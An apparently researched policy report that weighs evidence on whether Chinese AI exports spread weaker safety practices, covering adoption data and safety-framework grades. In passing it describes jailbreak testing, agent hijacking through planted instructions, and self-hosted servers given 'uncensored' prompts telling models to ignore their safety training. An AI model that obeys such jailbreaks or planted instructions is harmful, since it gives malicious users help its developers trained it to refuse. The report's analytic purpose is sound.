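# Would Chinese AI Exports Spread Without the Safety Frameworks of Western Labs? The Evidence

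## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Chinese companies make some of the most widely used AI models in the world. DeepSeek (a start-up in Hangzhou), Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the internet group Alibaba let anyone download many of their models for free, and Chinese firms such as Huawei sell the chips, cloud computing and data centres that models run on. Foreign customers use both, largely because they cost less than the American alternatives. Many people in US policy and the American AI industry think this is dangerous. They argue that AI is becoming infrastructure that hospitals, banks and ministries will depend on for decades, and that if China supplies it, it will come with weaker safety practices than Western labs follow.

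In its strongest form, the claim combines several linked assertions. Chinese developers test less for catastrophic risks than the leading US companies, publish less about the results and train their models to refuse less. Many then release those models in a form that nobody can withdraw. Countries with little capacity to check the models adopt them because they are inexpensive. Once a government has built its services on one supplier's data centres and models, changing supplier is slow and expensive, so the weaker safety practices persist. Close competition with these developers also pushes more careful ones to take less care.

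### Who makes the claim, and what they conclude

The fullest version of the claim is in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May by Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in China worry about AI risks, but says this has not produced "safety practices on par with labs in the US". According to the paper, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, that used a common jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference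 models. The paper then describes a hypothetical 2028 in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common around the world, especially in poorer countries, and host cheap models slightly behind the best.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) that Chinese open models have "systematically weaker safety guardrails than their American counterparts". Fedasiuk relies on the same CAISI test, which is weak evidence for a claim about the future because R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and DeepSeek had reached V4.1 by September 2026. Anthropic adds a newer case, an April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer weapons-related requests than US frontier models did.

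Simon Hedlin warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that without American competition, China may distribute "more dangerous models to every corner of the world". The argument also covers infrastructure. Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Axios for *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that China often supplies the underlying infrastructure along with the models at little or no cost. Weinstein said the result in poorer countries could be a "Huawei model on steroids".

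Proponents draw two policy conclusions. One is that the US should promote its own AI exports. In July 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* set up a programme to do this and to get other countries to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". Anthropic backs the effort in its paper. OpenAI had already offered governments a partnership in May 2025 for building on "democratic AI rails".

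The other conclusion is that US labs should not slow down alone. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, gives the general reasoning: if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That passage names no country. But US labs and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei still wants democratic governments and companies to slow the pace together, and to seek coordination with China while holding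 on to chip export controls. (China's commerce ministry criticised an earlier version of this plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.)

This conclusion depends on the comparison of safety practices more than it may seem to. If Chinese developers were as careful as American ones, losing ground to them might greatly affect military power but have little effect on the risk of accidents or misuse.

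### Open weights, hosted services and safeguards

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Running it on one's own or rented computers is called self-hosting. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and offer a hosted service through an app or a programming interface (API). Many Chinese models are available both ways. An outside company can also take the published weights and run its own service. For example, the American search start-up Perplexity once offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 with the censorship trained out, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding mentions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI reply to Anthropic's paper.

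Who can see a user's data depends on how the user accesses the model. A request to DeepSeek's own API goes to servers in China, and for the V3 model it could carry up to 100,000 words of code, documents and earlier conversation, according to Fedasiuk. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Users who host the model themselves avoid this. The China technology specialist Samm Sacks, quoted by Semafor, therefore holds that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server and not on who made the model. That seems right for data, but it doesn't help when a criminal owns the server and wants the model to write malware.

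Whether a safeguard travels with a model's weights depends on its type. Model-level safeguards are the refusals and other safe behaviour that a developer trains into the model. They travel with the weights, though users can often remove them with further training. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a provider runs around the model, and they stay on the provider's servers. A hosting company can cut off a customer who keeps asking for attack code, but it cannot control or recall a copy on that customer's own machine.

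None of this is specific to China. Anthropic acknowledged in a July 2026 statement that open-weight models may carry higher risk, and that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". Any comparison between a Chinese open-weight model and an American hosted one therefore mixes two differences, the country of origin and whether the weights are open.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results would stop or limit a release, and who decides. Anthropic's framework shows how much these policies can change. Under the older version, a model that reached a set level of dangerous capability triggered costly protections or even a pause. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic abandoned that design partly because it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model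 had reached the level. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Since 29 April 2026, it has also let an oversight trust request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

A safety framework binds only the developer. It can govern how the developer monitors a hosted model for as long as the service runs, but nearly everything it can achieve for an open-weight model has to happen before release.

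Models are only one of the layers that a country can export. The American order lists the rest:

- chips, servers and other hardware
- data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models and systems, with measures for their security and cybersecurity
- applications for fields such as health care, education or farming

Chinese firms often sell several layers of technology in one deal. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, observes that the cloud services, data centres and 5G networks they have built abroad provide ready infrastructure for Chinese models. Ding doubts that the layers are so closely tied and calls the idea of an all-Chinese or all-American system "fanciful at best". This matters for testing the claim because safety frameworks apply to models, and the country that supplies a data centre need not supply the models it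 runs. For example, Alibaba's Qwen could run in an American data centre, and a model from any country could run in one built by Huawei.

### Three meanings of "safety"

Labs with safety frameworks use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or in which its developer can no longer control it. Security officials often mean cybersecurity. They worry about backdoors hidden in the weights, data flowing to a foreign government, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. Human rights researchers mean freedom from state censorship and surveillance. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* explicitly uses the term this way, and warns that profit could lead companies in open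 societies to adopt similar practices.

China's own rules add to the confusion because they treat safety partly as a matter of political control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Beijing's approach to AI governance as "entrenching state control". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, similarly write that Chinese regulators have judged model safety first "through the lens of regime security". One Chinese standard directs developers to suspend users who repeatedly try to draw forbidden content out of a model. This is a system-level safeguard in form, but much of what it protects is the Communist Party.

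A model can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, yet Fedasiuk reports that they will often help with a phishing toolkit or a controlled substance where Claude or ChatGPT would almost always decline. Fedasiuk's list of threats includes cybersecurity risks (poisoned software supply chains and intelligence collection), misuse (help for malicious actors), and economic displacement, which is not a safety problem in any of the three senses. If a ministry bans DeepSeek from its phones to protect its data, the ban doesn't show how the model handles questions about pathogens.

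In its July statement, Anthropic says its greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger would remain even if China exported no AI, and Anthropic says open release is irrelevant to it.

### A forecast with two moving parts

The claim that Chinese AI exports would spread weaker safety practices is a prediction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote only that "good enough" Chinese systems may become the default in many places, and Anthropic's scenario depends on the US failing to tighten its controls. The prediction will come true only if Chinese AI keeps being exported and the safety practices behind it stay weaker.

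Neither is certain. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were already warning that month that the rules might soon change. Anthropic says in its own paper that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, more foreign customers may end up on hosted Chinese services. Those services can have filters and monitoring, which help against misuse, but they also send data to China, which is a different safety risk.

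### Five parts that evidence can settle

The claim breaks into five statements, each of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Chinese AI is spreading. Growth in actual use would support this: requests processed, paying customers, government contracts, data centres in operation. Download counts are weaker evidence, since many people download a model and never build anything on it. Evidence that businesses try Chinese models and then return to American ones would count against it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, urges policymakers to look at real deployment in detail for this reason.

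2. Chinese developers commit to less. The test is to set published frameworks side by side, company by company, and to check whether each developer did what it promised. Chinese labs with no framework, or with one that names no result that would stop a release, would support the statement. Chinese frameworks with comparable content would weaken it, and so would Western companies that publish nothing or quietly loosen their terms.

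3. Chinese models behave less safely. Here the evidence has to come from the same tests on models of similar capability and age, preferably from testers in more than one country. A gap that persists between Chinese and American *open-weight* models would be strong support. If the gap shrinks in newer versions, or disappears once open models face other open models, then age or the form of release explains more than nationality does.

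4. No rule makes the exports safe. A law in China or the US that required tests for catastrophic risk before a model went abroad would refute this, as would an importing country that set and enforced its own conditions. The sheer quantity of Chinese regulation would not, because a rule about political content can be strict and still leave bioweapons untouched. The American order on exports requires cybersecurity measures in each package and does not mention a safety framework.

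5. A larger Western market share would improve matters. This one is a counterfactual and the hardest to test. In its favour would be cases where customers took over a supplier's safety practices, or where rivals copied a careful leader. Amodei says the latter happens, and describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese version of the former: a country may adopt Chinese-style rules for convenience, because Chinese consultants advise the ministry and Huawei equipped its data centre. Against it would be American exports sold with no safety conditions, or American companies that cut corners to win the market. Ding is unconvinced that a large US lead makes AI safer, and cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who observe that the internet's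 American origins did not liberalise China, Russia or Iran. Much also depends on which layer the customer buys. A government that subscribes to a hosted American model gets the provider's filters with it, while one that buys American chips to run Qwen adds to America's market share and gets no American safeguards at all.

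## How much Chinese AI is used abroad, and in what form?

Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that people download. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, Chinese models have handled more text than American ones since about the end of April 2026. But customers there still spend most of their money on closed models. Nobody counts what runs on private servers. Exports of Chinese AI chips seem to have been small, at least up to 2025.

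### Downloads and derivatives

Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 onwards. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models led Chinese models by 177 million to 97 million, but Chinese models overtook them in late July 2025.

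Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives (models made by further training or adapting a published one) were based on Qwen, and about 1% were based on models from all other Chinese developers combined. By the autumn there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Hugging Face figures in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

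These download counts are a poor guide to how much the models are used. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so an automated software test that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one. The counts also don't show which country the downloader is in, and they leave out downloads from other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

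This way of counting favors small models the most. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another word for weights) make up about three-quarters of downloads. Among larger models, the Chinese lead is much less clear. The table shows the most downloaded Chinese and American model in each size class on 23 May 2026, from Lambert and Brand's data.

| Parameters | Top Chinese model | Downloads | Top American model | Downloads |
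|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0m | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5m |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8m | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6m |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8m | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4m |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6m | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3m |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3m | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6m |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4.4m | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8m |
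| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8m | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6m |

An American model came first in four of the seven size classes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nearly twice as many downloads as the five Chinese models in its class's top ten combined. In the class of largest models, however, Chinese models took eight of the top ten places. That class matters most for the claim about safety, because the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address come mainly from the most capable models. Small models, such as a two-billion-parameter Qwen that reads receipts, add very little to those risks even though they account for many downloads.

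Chinese models also reach users through versions released by American organisations. Many Chinese labs first built their models on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI recounts, but by 2026 the borrowing often went the other way. In the first seven months of the year, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed or fitted to particular hardware. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports this finding, which also comes from Hugging Face. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD posted the most new models, largely to suit their own chips. Many of these versions probably get little use, since 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Still, a customer can now get a Chinese model from a supplier in California, with whatever refusal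 training, if any, its Chinese developer gave it.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data are a better measure of use because they record how much text each model processes, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026.

Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of the growth was in agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. Chinese developers gained the most from the shift. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 3 August, DeepSeek passed Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

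Seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026). If that share held in November, Chinese open-weight models processed between 60% and 65% of all tokens on the platform.

Spending is a different story. Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of every dollar that customers spend on OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models therefore get at most a little over a quarter. (The closed share isn't a purely American share, since Chinese companies sell closed models too.)

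The two figures differ so much partly because of price and partly because of how agents work. An agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step, so it uses far more text than a person typing questions. In October 2026, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human user. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. Developers have a strong reason to give this repetitive work to the cheapest model that can do it. Token share therefore overstates how many people or businesses rely on Chinese models, while spending understates it.

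Press reports sometimes treat OpenRouter as if it were the world market. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, wrote that models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, which is about what OpenRouter alone was handling. Chu attributes 86.74 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones, but doesn't assign the other 66 trillion, nearly two-fifths of the total, to any country. The ratio of more than four to one between Chinese and American models therefore probably covers only the highest-ranked models. Even so, Chinese models processed at least half of the 172 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion.

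OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so low prices are likely to attract them more than most AI users. The data doesn't include people who use ChatGPT in a browser, companies with direct contracts with Anthropic, or firms that run Qwen on their own machines.

Developers on OpenRouter do not seem to get stuck with one supplier of open models. Meta had 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked there in January 2025, and none by August. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January. These shares cover only the ten most-used open models each month, which exaggerates the swings. If lock-in is a real danger, it must come mainly from data centres, long contracts and systems that governments have built around a particular model.

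### What share of paid use is American?

There are no good figures on how much businesses around the world spend on American and Chinese models. The closest available figures compare open models with closed ones. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models handled roughly a third of AI use but earned 4% of the revenue. Chinese developers can account for only part of that 4%, though they also earn money from closed models.

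Revenue is a weak measure of adoption because a company that hosts an open-weight model itself usually pays the developer nothing. Surveys help a little. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap more to missing tools and support than to model quality. Still, Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that American companies were starting to look abroad for AI as the performance gap closed.

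US companies therefore probably still earn most of the money in the market outside China. This is consistent with Chinese models spreading quickly, but not with their already being the default.

### Chatbot users and exposed servers

Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about one in six people worldwide used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. Microsoft bases its country-by-country estimates on anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices.

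Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Its share remained low in North America and Europe. In the countries where its share was highest, American services are restricted or people have little access to foreign technology. DeepSeek also did well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

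These shares are weak evidence that people prefer Chinese AI, since many users had no American service to choose. Belarus and Cuba also have low AI use overall, so a large share there means few users. In Singapore, by contrast, 63.4% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). A small market share in such a country could mean more users than a large share in Cuba. The DeepSeek estimates are also a year old, and Microsoft sells competing products.

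Self-hosting is the hardest form of use to measure. The best glimpse of it comes from servers that people have left open to the internet by mistake. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting exposes it to everyone. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a US security company, describes a 293-day scan with the firm Censys, mostly in 2025, that found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries.

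Meta's Llama was the most common model family on these servers, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether measured by servers, sightings or days online. Many operators install both American and Chinese models; 40,694 servers had both Llama and Qwen2.

Llama's lead is surprising given the download figures, but the scan predates much of Qwen's rise in 2026, and old installations can keep running for years. The sample is also skewed towards careless operators and hobbyists, since a ministry or bank with a competent security team wouldn't show up in it. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that nearly a third of the exposed servers were in China, so the scan doesn't measure only use abroad.

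### Chips, data centres and cloud regions

Much of the worry about lock-in concerns hardware, where the evidence for large exports is much thinner. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 of them that year, and that he expected most or all to go to companies in China. This suggests that Huawei had few to sell abroad because customers in China wanted them all. But the estimate is well over a year old and comes from an official whose job is to restrict Chinese chipmaking, and Huawei has since announced a new generation of chips for each year up to 2028.

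Chinese cloud services are more established. A cloud region is a group of data centres that serves customers in one area. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud had 29 regions, including those in mainland China, and announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Huawei opened regions in Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024.

The number of cloud regions doesn't measure how much AI runs in them. Most cloud customers store files, run websites or process payments, and a data centre built for this may have few of the chips that large models need. A region does provide a local sales team, an existing contract and a place to host Qwen without sending data to China. This is the Jamestown Foundation's "ready infrastructure" argument, and it seems sound as an argument about potential. Anthropic's 2028 scenario, in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres host much of the world's AI, is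 still hypothetical.

### Three national projects

Counting announcements as exports can overstate how much Chinese AI is used abroad, as a case in Malaysia shows. In May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's chips, with 3,000 Ascend servers in place by 2026. US officials took this as proof that the full set of Chinese technology had arrived in South-East Asia. A day later Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

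AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of South-East Asia. In November 2025 it released a version built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with further training on more than 100 billion tokens of text from the region. It had released a version based on Google's Gemma 3 a few months earlier. Users can download either version and run it themselves, so the choice of a Chinese base did not commit anyone to a Chinese supplier.

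In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that combines technology from three countries. They built it by further training the Chinese model Qwen2.5-32B and offered it on chips from Cerebras, an American company.

The projects in Singapore and the UAE support Jeffrey Ding's doubts about all-Chinese or all-American systems. In both, the Chinese contribution was a file anyone could download, so neither project needed an export contract with Alibaba to use it.

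### Why buyers choose Chinese systems

Many buyers choose mainly on price. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web-page design, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50. Hugging Face found that leading open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones for some uses and reached similar scores on some tests two to five months later. Companies that don't need the best model may readily choose the cheaper one. The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between January and November 2026, and OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers who moved to cheaper open-weight models, according to 凤凰网.

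On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first such increase for an open model. DeepSeek still led OpenRouter's ranking in October. The increase may matter less than it would for a closed model, because other companies can host the same weights and charge less.

Licensing and control also affect which models buyers choose. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow companies to modify a model and sell products based on it. In Mozilla's July report, 31% of buyers gave priority to licensing terms and 26% to ownership. Mozilla also counts 47 countries that restrict the processing of critical data abroad. A hospital in one of them may not be allowed to send patient records to a foreign server, but it can run Qwen on its own servers. Hugging Face (2026)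 similarly points out that governments can adapt open-weight models to local data under their own laws.

American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron offer this kind of control too, but Chinese ones have been better and more varied. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026. Because users of open models tend to pick whichever is best, a small lead in performance can turn into a large lead in adoption. Qwen also comes in many sizes, so a developer can test an idea on a laptop and later move to a larger model from the same family.

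Some users in poorer countries and smaller markets choose Chinese models for their language support. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, which gave AI Singapore a useful base for Malay, Thai and Tamil. Open weights also let local teams add languages that no large company would find profitable.

None of these reasons has much to do with safety frameworks. In Mozilla's September report, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, but those concerns are about their own data and legal duties.

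### Whose servers?

Nobody has published figures on how much of this use runs on Chinese companies' servers and how much on users' own, though some of the measures point to one or the other. Most of the people in Microsoft's estimates were probably using DeepSeek's app or an assistant on a Chinese phone, and both normally rely on servers that a Chinese company runs. Use through such servers is probably the main form of Chinese AI in Russia, Belarus and Cuba.

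Downloaded models, by contrast, run on servers that the users choose, as with the projects in Singapore and Abu Dhabi. For businesses and governments that can't send data abroad, self-hosting may be the only legal way to use a Chinese model.

A large part of the traffic fits neither description. OpenRouter had 131 hosting providers by November 2026, and several often competed to serve the same model. A request for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash might go to DeepSeek itself or to an outside host in another country, which could add its own filters and monitoring, or none. The high Chinese share on OpenRouter is therefore very weak evidence of how much data reaches China or what safeguards surround the models.

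Some people who run models on their own machines deliberately turn off the safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 exposed servers with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell a model to ignore its safety training.

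## Which developers have safety frameworks, and what do they commit to?

By December 2026, all the leading American developers had safety frameworks, as did one leading Chinese developer, DeepSeek, which published its first on 3 December. As of June, Z.ai, Alibaba and the top European developer, Mistral, had none. The American frameworks are mostly older and more detailed, but four of the American companies have loosened or dropped earlier promises to pause. There is little evidence that a framework has changed a release by either American or Chinese developers.

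### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

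| Company | Country | Overall grade | Points | Grade for safety framework | Full framework public by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
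| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the American scores vary so much that their average describes none of the companies well. Anthropic scored two points higher than xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which scored below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

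The four companies with the best grades from the Future of Life Institute are all American, and no Chinese company did better than a D-. At the bottom of the table, the three failing grades went to one company each from the US, China and Europe, from which the institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The lead of Western labs is real for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't extend to xAI or Mistral.

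The gap between the two countries is widest in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders can examine a model before release. All three Chinese companies got an F there, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which combines scores on safety benchmarks with a company's record on privacy, serious incidents and military work. Converted to points, the American grades average about 1.5 and the Chinese grades about 1.4, and Z.ai and Alibaba (both C-) beat Meta (D-). The index is therefore much better evidence of a gap in testing and disclosure than of a gap in how much harm the models do.

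### What the grades can't show

The index relies mainly on what companies publish, so it often doesn't distinguish companies that do little safety work from those that disclose little of it. DeepSeek may have been partly the second kind. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, September 2025) cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly finished an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek published nothing about the scope or results. Experts told the newspaper that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information to themselves. If so, some of the gap in published testing reflects less disclosure rather than less testing. Unpublished tests are still a problem for a foreign ministry deciding whether to use the model, because it can't check them.

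Chinese regulation also makes the grades harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the Western habit of writing voluntary policies. It says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect this regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This probably explains why two companies with no framework got a D- in the safety framework category, only one step below xAI, which has one.

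The allowance can't fully explain Alibaba's higher grade, because DeepSeek works under the same national laws and got an F. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and not every reviewer graded every domain, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. Readers can't find out why Alibaba did better than DeepSeek because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

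Some indicators also favour companies that take part in Western-led schemes. Companies get credit for reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and answering the institute's own survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered, but xAI and Mistral did not.

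The index also leaves out some developers that matter for exports, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent in China and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States. DeepSeek wasn't among the ten most capable developers when the institute chose its companies in April, before V4 was released, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

### What the American companies promise

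*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 companies. The policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protections. They also describe how the company will keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights and what limits it will put on the model's use. The 12 companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the UAE. They do not include Mistral or any Chinese company.

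A company can publish a framework with these headings without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on what they commit each company to do. The paper, from the non-profit research group SaferAI, uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on frameworks, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

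Anthropic got the highest of those grades. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is comparatively detailed and includes commitments to outside audits. But its thresholds are qualitative. The reviewers want numbers tied to levels of risk, because a company can dispute whether a model gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker more easily than it can dispute a test score.

The reviewers consider OpenAI's set of tests broader and its outside testing stronger. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's risks, but the company's leadership can override the group. The index recommends that OpenAI remove this override, promise to tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and check the risks of internal use before staff use a new model widely.

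Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and internal use to its Frontier Safety Framework. It is still unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Meta's newer framework describes possible threats in more detail than its earlier one and covers loss of control, but it includes no way to audit whether the company follows it.

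xAI's framework shows how little a published policy can mean. It names thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release. In their view this makes the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Mistral matters more to the comparison than its size suggests because it releases open-weight models and European governments treat it as a home-grown alternative. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. Two years later, neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, which adds that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

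Part of the American lead may come from legal requirements. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. It seems inconsistent to discount Chinese companies' safety work because their government requires it while giving American companies full credit for frameworks that California and the EU were about to require.

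### How the pledges to pause weakened

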